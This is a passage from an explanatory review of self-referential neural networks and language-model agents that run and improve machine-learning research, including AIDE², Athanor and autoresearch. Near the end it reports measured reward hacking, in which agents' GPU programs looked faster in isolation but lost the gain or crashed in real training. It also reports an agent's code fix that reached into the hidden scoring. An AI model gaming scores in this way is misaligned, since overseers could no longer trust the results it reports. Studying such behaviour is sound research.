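- A group of "analysing" units outputs an address. At the next step, another input unit receives the current weight of the connection at that address.
- A group of "modifying" units also outputs an address, and one further unit outputs a number $\Delta$, which the system adds to the weight at that address.

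In symbols, the reading and writing steps are

$$val(t+1) = \sum_{i,j} g\big(\|ana(t) - adr(w_{ij})\|^2\big)\, w_{ij}(t)$$

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\, g\big(\|adr(w_{ij}) - mod(t)\|^2\big)$$

The function $g$ is 1 when two addresses match and close to zero when they differ. If a weight is 0.5, the modifying units output its address and $\Delta$ is -0.2, the weight becomes 0.3 and the others keep their values. The connections leading to the modifying units also have addresses, so the network can change how it chooses later changes. It has to read its weights one at a time, because a separate reading unit for every connection would add several new connections, which would need reading units too.

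Schmidhuber's main result is that, in principle, suitable weights could make such a network run any learning algorithm that fits within limited memory and time, and revise the algorithm as it runs. With enough units and enough time steps per input, a recurrent network can compute anything that a conventional computer with those limits can, and here the inputs include errors and weights, and the outputs include weight changes. The argument doesn't show that training would find suitable weights.

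During training, gradient descent adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total error over a sequence. The network changes its own weights within each sequence. Schmidhuber notes that not everything can be adaptive, because the rule that favours lower errors has to stay fixed.

The papers describe two drawbacks of the design. First, the computation per time step grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$ for $n$ connections. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 connections require about ten million operations, and a million connections require about 20 trillion. Second, the error surface has many local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck even though better weights exist elsewhere. Schmidhuber calls the work a "thought experiment" in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, and neither paper includes a test of the design.

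### One matrix that updates itself

Almost thirty years later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues built a version that changes many weights at once (*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, 2022). They started from fast weight programmers, in which a "slow" network continually rewrites the weights of a "fast" one, but stays fixed itself after training. Adding a third network to rewrite the slow one would leave the third fixed, and so on without end. The self-referential weight matrix avoids this by rewriting its own weights.

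For each input $x_t$, the matrix $W_{t-1}$ produces an output $y_t$, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a learning-rate signal $\beta_t$, and then updates itself:

$$y_t,\, k_t,\, q_t,\, \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

The function $\phi$ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and $\sigma$ maps $\beta_t$ to a number between 0 and 1. The network uses the key and the query as addresses. It looks up the value that the matrix currently gives for each, then changes the matrix to move the key's value towards the query's. These equations don't include a correct answer, so in a classification task the labels of the example images are given as part of the input, and the starting matrix $W_0$ has to turn them into useful updates.

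With two inputs and one output, the matrix has six rows: one for the output, two each for the key and the query, and one for the learning rate. Two of them are enough to follow an update. Let the first row below produce the output and the second the learning-rate signal:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that after applying $\phi$, the input and the key are both (1, 0) and the query is (0, 1). In practice $\phi$ only comes close to these values, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

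1. The input picks out the first column, so the output is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0. The learning rate is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.
2. The key also picks out the first column, (0.2, 0), and the query picks out the second, (0.8, 2).
3. The difference between them is (0.6, 2). Half of it, (0.3, 1), goes into the first column.

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.8\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

If the same input comes again, the output is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The update also raised the learning-rate signal from 0 to 1, so the next update uses a learning rate of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The rows for the key and the query change in the same way, which can affect what the matrix overwrites next.

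### Tests on images and games

Irie and colleagues first tested few-shot learning on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet, a dataset of photographs. The model reads one or five labelled examples from each of five classes and then classifies a new image, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Omniglot, one example | Mini-ImageNet, one example | Mini-ImageNet, five examples |
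|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential matrix | 97.4% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| DeltaNet | 97.2% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| MAML | 98.7% | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| HyperTransformer | 96.2% | 53.8% | 67.1% |

The most informative comparison is with DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer that has a similar update but keeps its slow network fixed, so the difference between the two models comes from self-reference. On these tasks, self-reference brought no clear benefit. MAML, which learns good starting weights for ordinary gradient descent, did slightly better than both models.

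Self-reference seemed more useful when the task changed without warning. In one test, the images switched from Omniglot to Mini-ImageNet in the middle of a sequence. The self-referential matrix and DeltaNet were level on Omniglot, but on Mini-ImageNet the self-referential matrix classified 53.3% of the images correctly and DeltaNet 50.4%.

The researchers also trained each agent to play six ProcGen games and tested it on new levels. The self-referential agent had an average normalised score of 20.0, compared with 18.6 for DeltaNet and 15.3 for the same design without self-modification. The standard deviations were between 1.7 and 1.9 points. Self-modification therefore probably helped, but the lead over DeltaNet could easily be chance. When the researchers erased the agent's changes to its weights at short, regular intervals, its score fell to 16.1, so the benefit depended on changes that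 built up over a longer time.

The agent could set its own learning rates anywhere from 0 to 1, but they stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. Self-modification slowed training on the games to 1,700 steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for a network without adaptive weights.

### Learning to keep old skills

A matrix that rewrites itself can overwrite something it still needs. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, tried to make it learn a way of avoiding this. The matrix reads examples of task A, which turn it into $W_A$, and then examples of task B, which turn it into $W_{A,B}$. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights to minimise

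$$-\log p(A \mid W_A) - \log p(B \mid W_{A,B}) - \log p(A \mid W_{A,B})$$

where each term measures how well the matrix classifies new images from one task. The last term rewards it for still knowing task A after learning task B.

Without that term, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20%, which is chance level, as soon as the matrix learned the second. The forgetting appeared during meta-training just as the model became able to learn the second kind of task. Gradient descent apparently finds a procedure that erases old knowledge more easily than one that preserves it.

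The researchers then compared the method with others on Split-MNIST, which presents the ten digits as five successive tasks of two digits each. None of the methods could store images from earlier tasks. In the easier version, the model only has to classify an image as the first or second digit of its pair, while in the harder version it has to choose among all ten digits.

| Method | Easier version | Harder version |
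|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58.9% | 19.8% |
| GeMCL, another meta-learned method | 63.8% | 79.0% |
| Self-referential matrix | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The learned procedure beat every hand-designed method in the comparison, but it had the advantage of meta-training on many other image tasks, including sequences of five tasks. It also transferred poorly to less familiar images. With a large pretrained vision model supplying the features, it reached 68.3% on a reduced version of Split-CIFAR100 with five tasks of two classes. Two methods designed for pretrained models had scored 83.9% and 86.5% on the harder full version. Part of the problem was learning the tasks in the first place, since the matrix scored only 67.6% on one of the five even when it learned that task alone.

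### Self-modifying models for text

*Nested Learning*, which treats optimisers as memories of past gradients, also proposes a self-modifying model for text. Its design has a main memory and separate small networks that produce the key, the value, the learning rate and the rate of forgetting. Each of these components is a memory $M$ that changes as the model reads. It generates its own target $\hat v_t = M_{t-1}(v_t)$ from the shared value $v_t$ and then updates itself:

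$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) - \eta_t \nabla L(M_{t-1};\, k_t, \hat v_t)$$

The first part weakens old content, especially content stored under the current key. The second part is a gradient step that brings the memory's output for the key closer to the target. The model therefore performs gradient descent as it runs, towards targets it generates itself. Only the part that produces the queries stays fixed.

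To speed up training, the model processes text in chunks and computes all the updates for a chunk from the weights at the end of the previous one. If a chunk has 64 tokens, a change at the first token cannot influence how the model computes its updates until the 65th, so the self-modification is less immediate than the formula implies.

The full architecture, Hope, adds a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. The fast blocks adapt to recent text, while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. The researchers converted Llama 3 models with about three billion and eight billion weights to update their blocks in this way, then trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. In three text classification tasks where new classes kept arriving, the converted models were more accurate than elastic weight consolidation and the same Llama models learning from examples in the prompt. The conversion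 changed only the speed at which existing blocks update and did not add the self-modifying memories, so these results are evidence for memories of different speeds rather than for self-reference.

A network that sets its own learning rate can also become unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part to image models. It found that the unrestricted update prevented stable training, and added a scheme to control the step size.

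### Selection instead of gradients

Most of these systems use gradient descent in the outer loop, but selection can replace it. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022), each network makes all of its own changes, and the system runs the better-performing versions more often, using a selection rule that is outside the networks. The networks learned to solve simple control problems and bandit tasks, in which a player has to find out which of several options gives the highest reward.

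Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, argues that selection is necessary because gradients vanish or explode over long runs, as they do when meta-training a learned optimiser. Random search avoids that problem but scales badly. In a network with $d$ weights, a random step of the best size improves the loss by only about $1/d$, so a billion weights would make progress hopelessly slow. Yom's answer is a network that learns to generate promising variations of itself. Its weights and activations change together under fixed rules with some randomness, and the inner loop repeats these steps:

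1. Make about ten copies of the current network and let each develop for a time $\mu$.
2. Save every copy, then run it further several times and measure its later performance.
3. Choose the copy with the best average, return to its saved state and start again.

Unusually, the method returns to the saved state, because a copy's ability to learn may peak before its performance shows it. In a toy simulation with two variables, the ability to learn peaked at a time of about 0.25, but differences in performance were clearest at about 1, when the winner had already lost some of that ability. The outer loop has to tune only two numbers, $\mu$ and the length of the evaluation.

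Yom's only evidence is toy examples such as this one, and Yom leaves the design of an actual network to a later paper. Yom also writes that the original vision of self-referential networks "has not been realized in experiments". That is fair if it refers to open-ended improvement, which Irie and colleagues left for future tests, but too strong if it refers to any useful self-modification, since the 2022 matrix learned some.

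### How far the self-reference goes

The trained networks in this section need no separate optimiser while they run, but they all depend on something outside them. In most cases, gradient descent has already set their starting weights, which determine how they will modify themselves. For example, in the experiments on forgetting, one extra term in the outer loss determined whether the matrix erased its old skills or kept them.

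The form of the update is also fixed, and for the self-referential matrix this is a strong restriction. Inserting the definitions of $v_t$ and $\bar v_t$ into the update gives

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\Big[I + \sigma(\beta_t)\big(\phi(q_t) - \phi(k_t)\big)\phi(k_t)^{\top}\Big]$$

Every new column is therefore a combination of the old columns. In the worked example, the first column moved halfway towards the second. However long the sequence, the two columns stay on the straight line through their starting positions, so the 12 weights of the full six-row matrix can vary in only two ways. The version in the experiments loosens this restriction by using separate learning rates for the output, key, query and learning-rate rows. Within each group of rows, however, every new column is still a combination of the starting columns, with coefficients that depend on the new data.

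Large parts of the networks don't modify themselves. In the image and game experiments, the convolutional layers that processed the pictures stayed fixed after training. Irie and colleagues also wrote a version in which every layer of the image model could rewrite itself, but it was too slow for experiments.

The changes a network makes to its own weights during a run usually disappear when the run ends. Schmidhuber's training procedure discards the final weights after each sequence, the game-playing agents started every episode from the same matrix, and *Nested Learning* notes that knowledge from the context is lost once the context is removed. Earlier sequences can affect a new one only through the starting weights. Schmidhuber suggested keeping the final weights if they do better than the best ones so far, which would let a network pass on its own changes.

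Self-reference also adds no new kind of computation. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* points out that an ordinary network with memory can represent the same behaviour, because it can store in its activations what a self-referential network stores in its weights. For example, the transformers in algorithm distillation improved at new tasks while their weights stayed fixed. The advantage of changing weights may be that they have far more room to store what the network learns during a sequence. A layer with 256 units has 256 activations but about 65,000 weights.

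### A program with its own description

None of these networks uses a complete description of itself. A program can produce such a description by storing a template and filling it in with itself. It then doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. For example, anyone who follows this English instruction writes the same line again: *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*.

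Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply the general form of this trick, Kleene's second recursion theorem. Take any procedure $f$ that turns one program into another and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that some program $e$ behaves exactly like its own transformed version:

$$\mathrm{run}(e) \simeq \mathrm{run}(f(e))$$

Now let $f(x)$ be a program that simulates $x$ for at most $T$ steps, since the simulation might otherwise never end. The theorem then gives a program that obtains its own code and simulates itself within that limit. Zhang and colleagues add a step that evaluates the simulation and another that changes the code, so the program outputs a revised version of itself, which can repeat the process. They conjecture that self-improvement can continue without outside help only in systems with this kind of structure.

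The theorem does not show whether training would produce such a program, and Zhang and colleagues state that it does not establish introspection in any particular language model. A language model normally has no access to its own weights, which would be far too large to fit in its prompt anyway. The theorem also does not guarantee that the revisions are improvements. That depends on how the program evaluates and changes its code, and no general procedure can decide whether a revision is better.

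A program cannot find out its final output in advance by simulating itself if every simulated step takes at least one real step, because the simulated copy is still running its own simulation when the $T$ steps run out. It can, however, examine parts of its code or try them on small problems. Software agents that rewrite their own code can do this too, but they often leave the language model they rely on unchanged.

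## Research agents that learn from their own experiments

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model repeatedly edit files, run commands and read the results. Given a training program and a score to improve, such an agent can plan and run machine learning experiments with little human help. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, so the agent can carry what it learns from one experiment to later ones only through the code it has kept and a written record.

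### The autoresearch loop

The best-known example is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), in which an agent works overnight to improve the training of a small language model. A person writes the instructions in one file, and a second file prepares the data and measures the result. The agent may change only a third file, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop:

1. The agent reads the code and thinks of a change, such as a different learning rate or an extra layer.
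2. It edits the code and trains the model for five minutes.
3. It reads the score.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version, and in both cases it starts again.

The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode new text, so lower is better. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would need eight. The score doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens, and every run lasts equally long, so the agent can compare very different designs. But because the run time is fixed, results from different hardware are not comparable.

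In one overnight run, the agent carried out 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. In a later run, it carried out about 700 experiments over two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that 20 of the changes helped and that together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Fewer than 3% of the experiments therefore led to a lasting improvement.

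Kahn points out that the agent doesn't improve itself, because it trains a different, much smaller model. Some critics also saw little new in the loop, since automated searches over designs and settings have existed for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, partly because a language model can write any code and learn from previous experiments.

A known weakness of keeping only immediate improvements is that an agent can miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose a wider network helps only with a lower learning rate, and the lower rate does harm on its own. An agent that tests one change at a time will reject both. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, studied this problem in an agent that spent ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours designing an image classifier. In roughly 100 experiments,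 a single early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10. The agent mostly proposed small, safe changes, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute mainly to the keep-or-discard rule.

The agent also made hardly any progress for a long time. It recovered after the researchers gave it access to scientific literature, but they changed other parts of the procedure at the same time, and there was only one run.

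### What the agents write down

If $H_{t-1}$ is the record after $t-1$ experiments, the agent chooses the next change $a_t$ and then adds the result $s_t$ to the record:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(a_t, s_t)\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing, which depends on the language model and the instructions. Systems differ in what they store and how much of it the agent reads. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) uses a simple version. The language model receives the best training program so far and the history of trials, and returns a complete replacement for the program. The agents in *TrainExplorer* (2026) start with a library of lessons from earlier training runs. After each new experiment, one agent compares the change in the code with the change in the scores and writes down a lesson for later use.

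*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several agents that share a record, each specialising in one part of the training program, such as the optimiser or the data. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps almost everything.

| System | What it stores | What an agent reads |
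|---|---|---|
| Safdar and Saadeldin | reason for each change, related literature, exact change, budget, result | in later phases, the whole log at the start of each session |
| Ning and colleagues | hypothesis, summary of the edit, score, running time, reason for any crash | the current best, its own recent trials and those of related specialists |
| Zhou and colleagues | log of requests and results, ancestry of every checkpoint, full transcripts, all versions of the agents' files | whatever it looks up, including its teammates' work |

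### Taking the record away

Ning and colleagues tested their agents on three tasks. In Parameter Golf, the agents had to improve a language model that fits into 16 megabytes and trains within ten minutes, and the agents reduced the loss by 0.81%. The second task was to pretrain a small language model on a fixed budget, and the agents raised the score on a set of language tests by 38.7%. The third was to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible, and the agents cut the training time by 4.6%.

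They needed 1,197 trials for this, of which 45 were improvements and 592 were valid but no better. The other 560 failed, for example by crashing or exceeding a limit, but some of these failures were useful. One Parameter Golf trial had a good loss but was 2,056 bytes too large. The log recorded both numbers, and a few trials later an agent freed enough space to make the same idea work.

One agent's success could also give later agents new ideas. In the pretraining task, an agent replaced a slow attention routine, so runs finished early. Later agents saw in the record that there was time to spare and used it to train on more text, which produced the largest single gain of that search.

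The researchers repeated the first 200 trials of Parameter Golf without the record to measure its contribution. The agents still received the best program so far and its score, so this setup resembles the current-state baselines of earlier sections. The starting loss was 1.0810 bits per byte.

| Arrangement | Improvements in 200 trials | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record | 16 | 1.0731 |
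| Ten agents with identical instructions and a shared record | 10 | 1.0745 |
| One agent with a record | 14 | 1.0754 |
| Ten specialists without a record | 3 | 1.0774 |

Without the record, the specialists reduced the loss less than half as much as they did with it, and they found nothing new in their last 125 trials. They also exceeded the time limit for evaluation in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% with the record. The best program was already close to this limit, which the specialists could learn only from the record.

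The record seems to have helped the agents in ways besides warning them about the time limit, which a single sentence in the instructions could have done. The ten identical agents exceeded the limit almost as often, in 59.0% of trials, yet they found ten improvements instead of three. However, the study reports only one run of each arrangement.

### A model trained by a team of agents

Athanor is a larger test. Four agents, each running Claude Opus 5.5 with eight graphics processors, spent 104 hours turning Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model trained only to continue text, into a general assistant. They could use public data and their own checkpoints, but no other model as a teacher. The researchers gave them no advice and kept a second set of tests secret.

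| Model | Tests the agents could see | Secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' best model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The last two rows are the developer's own versions of the same base model. The agents' model is statistically tied with the first of them overall, but it does better on tasks that need a series of actions and worse on logic and mathematics. Much of the public data came from stronger models, so the agents had some indirect help from teacher models.

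The campaign shows how agents use a shared record. One agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next token, as most of the tests required. During reinforcement learning, the agent therefore had the model produce a quarter of its practice answers that way. With this change and a new set of problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Another agent used the same change in a model that reached 61.7. After hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents.

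The agents also found a bias in their own results. A search that keeps the highest-scoring models tends to keep some that scored well by luck, so from the second day the agents retested 23 of their best models. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores, though the average difference was only 0.4 points.

But the agents did not use their experiments to question their early choices. Within an hour, all four had built their training data mainly from the same public collection, and they never compared two data sources under otherwise equal conditions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that four copies of one language model start with the same preferences. Progress also became expensive, with the last six points taking about $8,000 of the campaign's total of about $11,800. The study did not include a team without the record, so it doesn't show how much the record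 contributed to the result.

### Predicting an experiment before it runs

An agent can think of experiments much faster than it can run them. The forecasts in an earlier section used the first part of a run, but a prediction made before the run starts would not require running any of it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether language models can make such predictions from the records of other experiments.

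They collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours to produce. Five settings involved pretraining ordinary language models, and the others covered diffusion language models, mathematics training, reinforcement learning for code, and faster text generation. Each record describes the setting, the exact change to the code or configuration, and the result. A research world model $M$ predicts the gain $\hat g$ from a proposed change $a$ in a setting $E$, given past records $H$:

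$$\hat g = M(E, a, H)$$

In most tests $M$ was Claude Opus 5, with all the records in its prompt and no further training. The researchers used rank correlation to measure how well the predicted ranking of experiments matched the real one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and -1 means the reverse order.

| Predictor | Records from the same setting | Records from other settings |
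|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Average of the most similar past experiments | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Linear regression on past experiments | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Each column averages a different group of five settings, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The simple predictor in the second row predicts the median result of the most similar past experiments. It did slightly better than the language model without records when the past experiments came from the same setting, but much worse when they came from other settings.

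Nanochat, one of the pretraining settings, shows why. Its standard recipe already uses the Muon optimiser. For a proposed variant of Muon, the simple predictor found that most similar changes in other settings had helped, so it predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. The change made the model worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would make the model worse by 0.035. A predictor has to account for the starting recipe, because similar changes can have different effects on different recipes. Records from other settings raised Claude Opus 5's rank correlation on Nanochat from 0.57 to 0.71.

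The average benefit across settings is smaller and less certain than the benefit within a single setting. For two of the five target settings, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero. The average error in the predicted gain fell by only about 7%, and in one setting it rose. Records from other settings helped more with ranking experiments than with estimating the size of their effects.

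The records mattered more than the choice of language model. In one pretraining setting, the rank correlations of 13 models ranged from -0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason as long as possible raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest level of reasoning raised it to 0.89. More computation did not make up for missing results from past experiments, and the same was true when language models forecast training curves.

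### Choosing which experiments to run

To test whether better rankings lead to better choices, Wang and colleagues simulated a research project in that pretraining setting. In each of eight rounds, the predictor received 16 new ideas and chose three experiments, whose results it could use from then on. After 24 experiments, the best gain found by predictors that started with 244 records from the same setting was 15.8% larger than the best gain found by those that started with none. With 244 records from other settings, the advantage was 11.6%. These results are averaged over five such projects.

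The simulation tests how well a predictor chooses among existing ideas, because the same ideas arrived regardless of its choices. A real agent would also use the record to think of new ideas. The percentages refer to the gain over the standard recipe, so the model's actual score improved by much less.

Chance also limits how well any predictor can do here. In a separate test in the same setting, the predictor chose three of 16 candidates. Without records, the best of its three choices was on average 0.0028 bits per byte worse than the best candidate. With records, the average gap was 0.0007. Three runs of the unchanged recipe had a standard deviation of 0.0054, which is larger than either gap, so the best candidate's lead may often have been luck.

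Predicting 16 results costs about $6.30, or 5% of the cost of one typical experiment, but the records of past experiments that the method needs are expensive to produce. A team that had to run 244 experiments to choose 24 more would do better to treat the 244 as its search. The method makes sense for teams that already have the records, and the result for other settings is encouraging because those records can come from earlier projects. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of failed experiments too.

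### From proofs to tests

The agents described so far improve the training of another model. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It makes a change only if it can prove that the change has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rewrite}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no rewrite}]$$

The utility $u$ is a measure of success that the designer chooses. Proofs like this are seldom practical. For example, nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt will make a language model write better programs. Ren and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications unless they have led to a lasting acceleration in reward.

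The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, also relies on test results instead of proofs. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system tests the new versions on software engineering tasks. It keeps an archive of versions, so a new attempt can start from an older agent or the current best. This partly avoids the weakness of keeping only changes that help immediately. However, an agent's skill at fixing software is only an indirect measure of its skill at improving agents.

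Luck also affects test scores. Suppose the scores of equally good agents vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 99 such scores will on average be about 0.025 above the true value. A system that tests many versions will therefore seem to improve even if none of them is better, so its final version needs a separate test.

### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied this approach to agents that do machine learning research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs for a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent improves the code of the first:

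1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far.
2. The new version works on every task until it has spent a fixed amount of money. A public score shows it how well each attempt does.
3. The new version hands in one program per task, and the system scores these programs on hidden data.
4. If the average hidden score is the highest so far, the new version becomes the basis for the next rewrite.

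For $T$ tasks, the grade of agent $a$ is

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{priv}(\hat x_t)$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the program the agent hands in for task $t$ and $r_t^{priv}$ is its hidden score. The hidden data made a clear difference. Across three runs of the system, about a quarter of the rejected versions with a grade had beaten the current best on the public scores. A loop without hidden grading would have accepted them.

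The main run took eight days and produced 100 versions, including the original. The system accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The outer agent, which Srikanth and colleagues' company had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

### What the rewrites changed

The original research agent always worked on its highest-scoring program. The final version, number 85, divides its effort among five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting the program completely. It usually picks a strategy with a standard rule called UCB1, which adds a bonus for strategies it has rarely tried. In its usual form, the rule picks the strategy $i$ with the highest

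$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the strategy's average score, $n_i$ is how often the agent has tried it and $n$ is the total number of tries. After 50 tries, a strategy with an average of 0.5 from four tries gets a value of 1.90, while one with an average of 0.7 from 40 tries gets 1.14. The agent therefore tries the first strategy again before giving up on it.

Version 85 also reads much less of its own record. The original agent put every earlier program and its output into each prompt, so its prompts grew until some runs exceeded the language model's limit and stopped. Version 85 instead includes a short summary of recent attempts, plus up to three of the most common error messages if at least 15% of its programs have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically seven times shorter than the original's on one group of tests and about 50 times shorter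 on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent could make more attempts with the same budget. Ning and colleagues' agents did badly without a record, but this result shows that reading the whole record can also be wasteful.

Another change, in version 85, fixed a fault in the test. On one task, a single failed case had made the hidden scoring program crash on all the others. The agent did not exploit the fault, but the fix shows that its code could affect the hidden scoring. Part of the rise in the grade may therefore come from this fix rather than from better research.

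### Results on new tests

Srikanth and colleagues then used four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. They cover programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and a physics-based weather model.

| Agent | Programming contests | Machine learning competitions | Research code | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
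| Version 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Both later versions clearly improved on the original, so the higher grade was not just luck. The comparison with the human-built agent is less clear. Version 85 did far better on programming contests, but the human-built agent did no better than the original there. The two did equally well on research code, and the difference between them on machine learning competitions was about the size of the statistical uncertainty. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent.

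The type of budget may explain part of this pattern. On research code, every agent had the same number of steps, while the other benchmarks mainly limited cost. Short prompts allow an agent more steps only where cost is the limit.

The better versions also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then used the programs in real training, and counted a case as reward hacking if a program that had seemed at least 2% faster lost more than half of that speed-up or crashed. This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the original agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%, only three more cases than version 85.

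The grade didn't measure this behaviour directly, and the study doesn't show which rewrites reduced it. One possible cause is an instruction that version 85 adds to its prompts whenever it writes code. The instruction reminds the language model that hidden data will decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that work generally.

### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

AIDE² improved only the code around the language models, whose weights stayed fixed in both loops. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash. The surrounding code can greatly affect performance. With a larger budget on the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash in version 85 scored 1,858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in the original agent scored 1,796. Part of the gap may be because the original agent overfilled its prompts, which ended 48 of its runs early.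 On the machine learning competitions, version 85 did not clearly improve Claude Fable 5's results.

The main run is also not self-referential in the strict sense, because a fixed, human-built agent wrote every change to the agent being improved. For improvement to compound, a discovered agent would have to be better at finding the next improvement than the agent that discovered it.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting version 47 in charge of the outer loop. They compared three 50-step runs led by version 47 with three led by the human-built agent, all starting from the same research agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Version 47 got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much to draw a conclusion. The test therefore shows that a discovered agent can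 run the loop without an obvious loss of quality, but not that it is better at improving other agents.

### Whether AI research is speeding up

Agents can save researchers a lot of work without making research as a whole much faster. In the Athanor campaign, the agents were reasoning or using tools for about 9% of the time and waiting for experiments for 87%. If something speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

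$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.09$, even infinitely fast agents would finish the same experiments only 1.1 times as fast. A larger speedup would require shorter or fewer experiments. Predicting results from old records is meant to make this possible.

AI's overall effect on the pace of research is also hard to measure. Srikanth and colleagues note that progress usually takes more and more effort as research gets harder. AI could therefore contribute a great deal while the pace stays the same, because progress would have slowed without it. Distinguishing this from a case in which AI made little difference would require comparing similar research teams with and without AI agents, given the same computing power.
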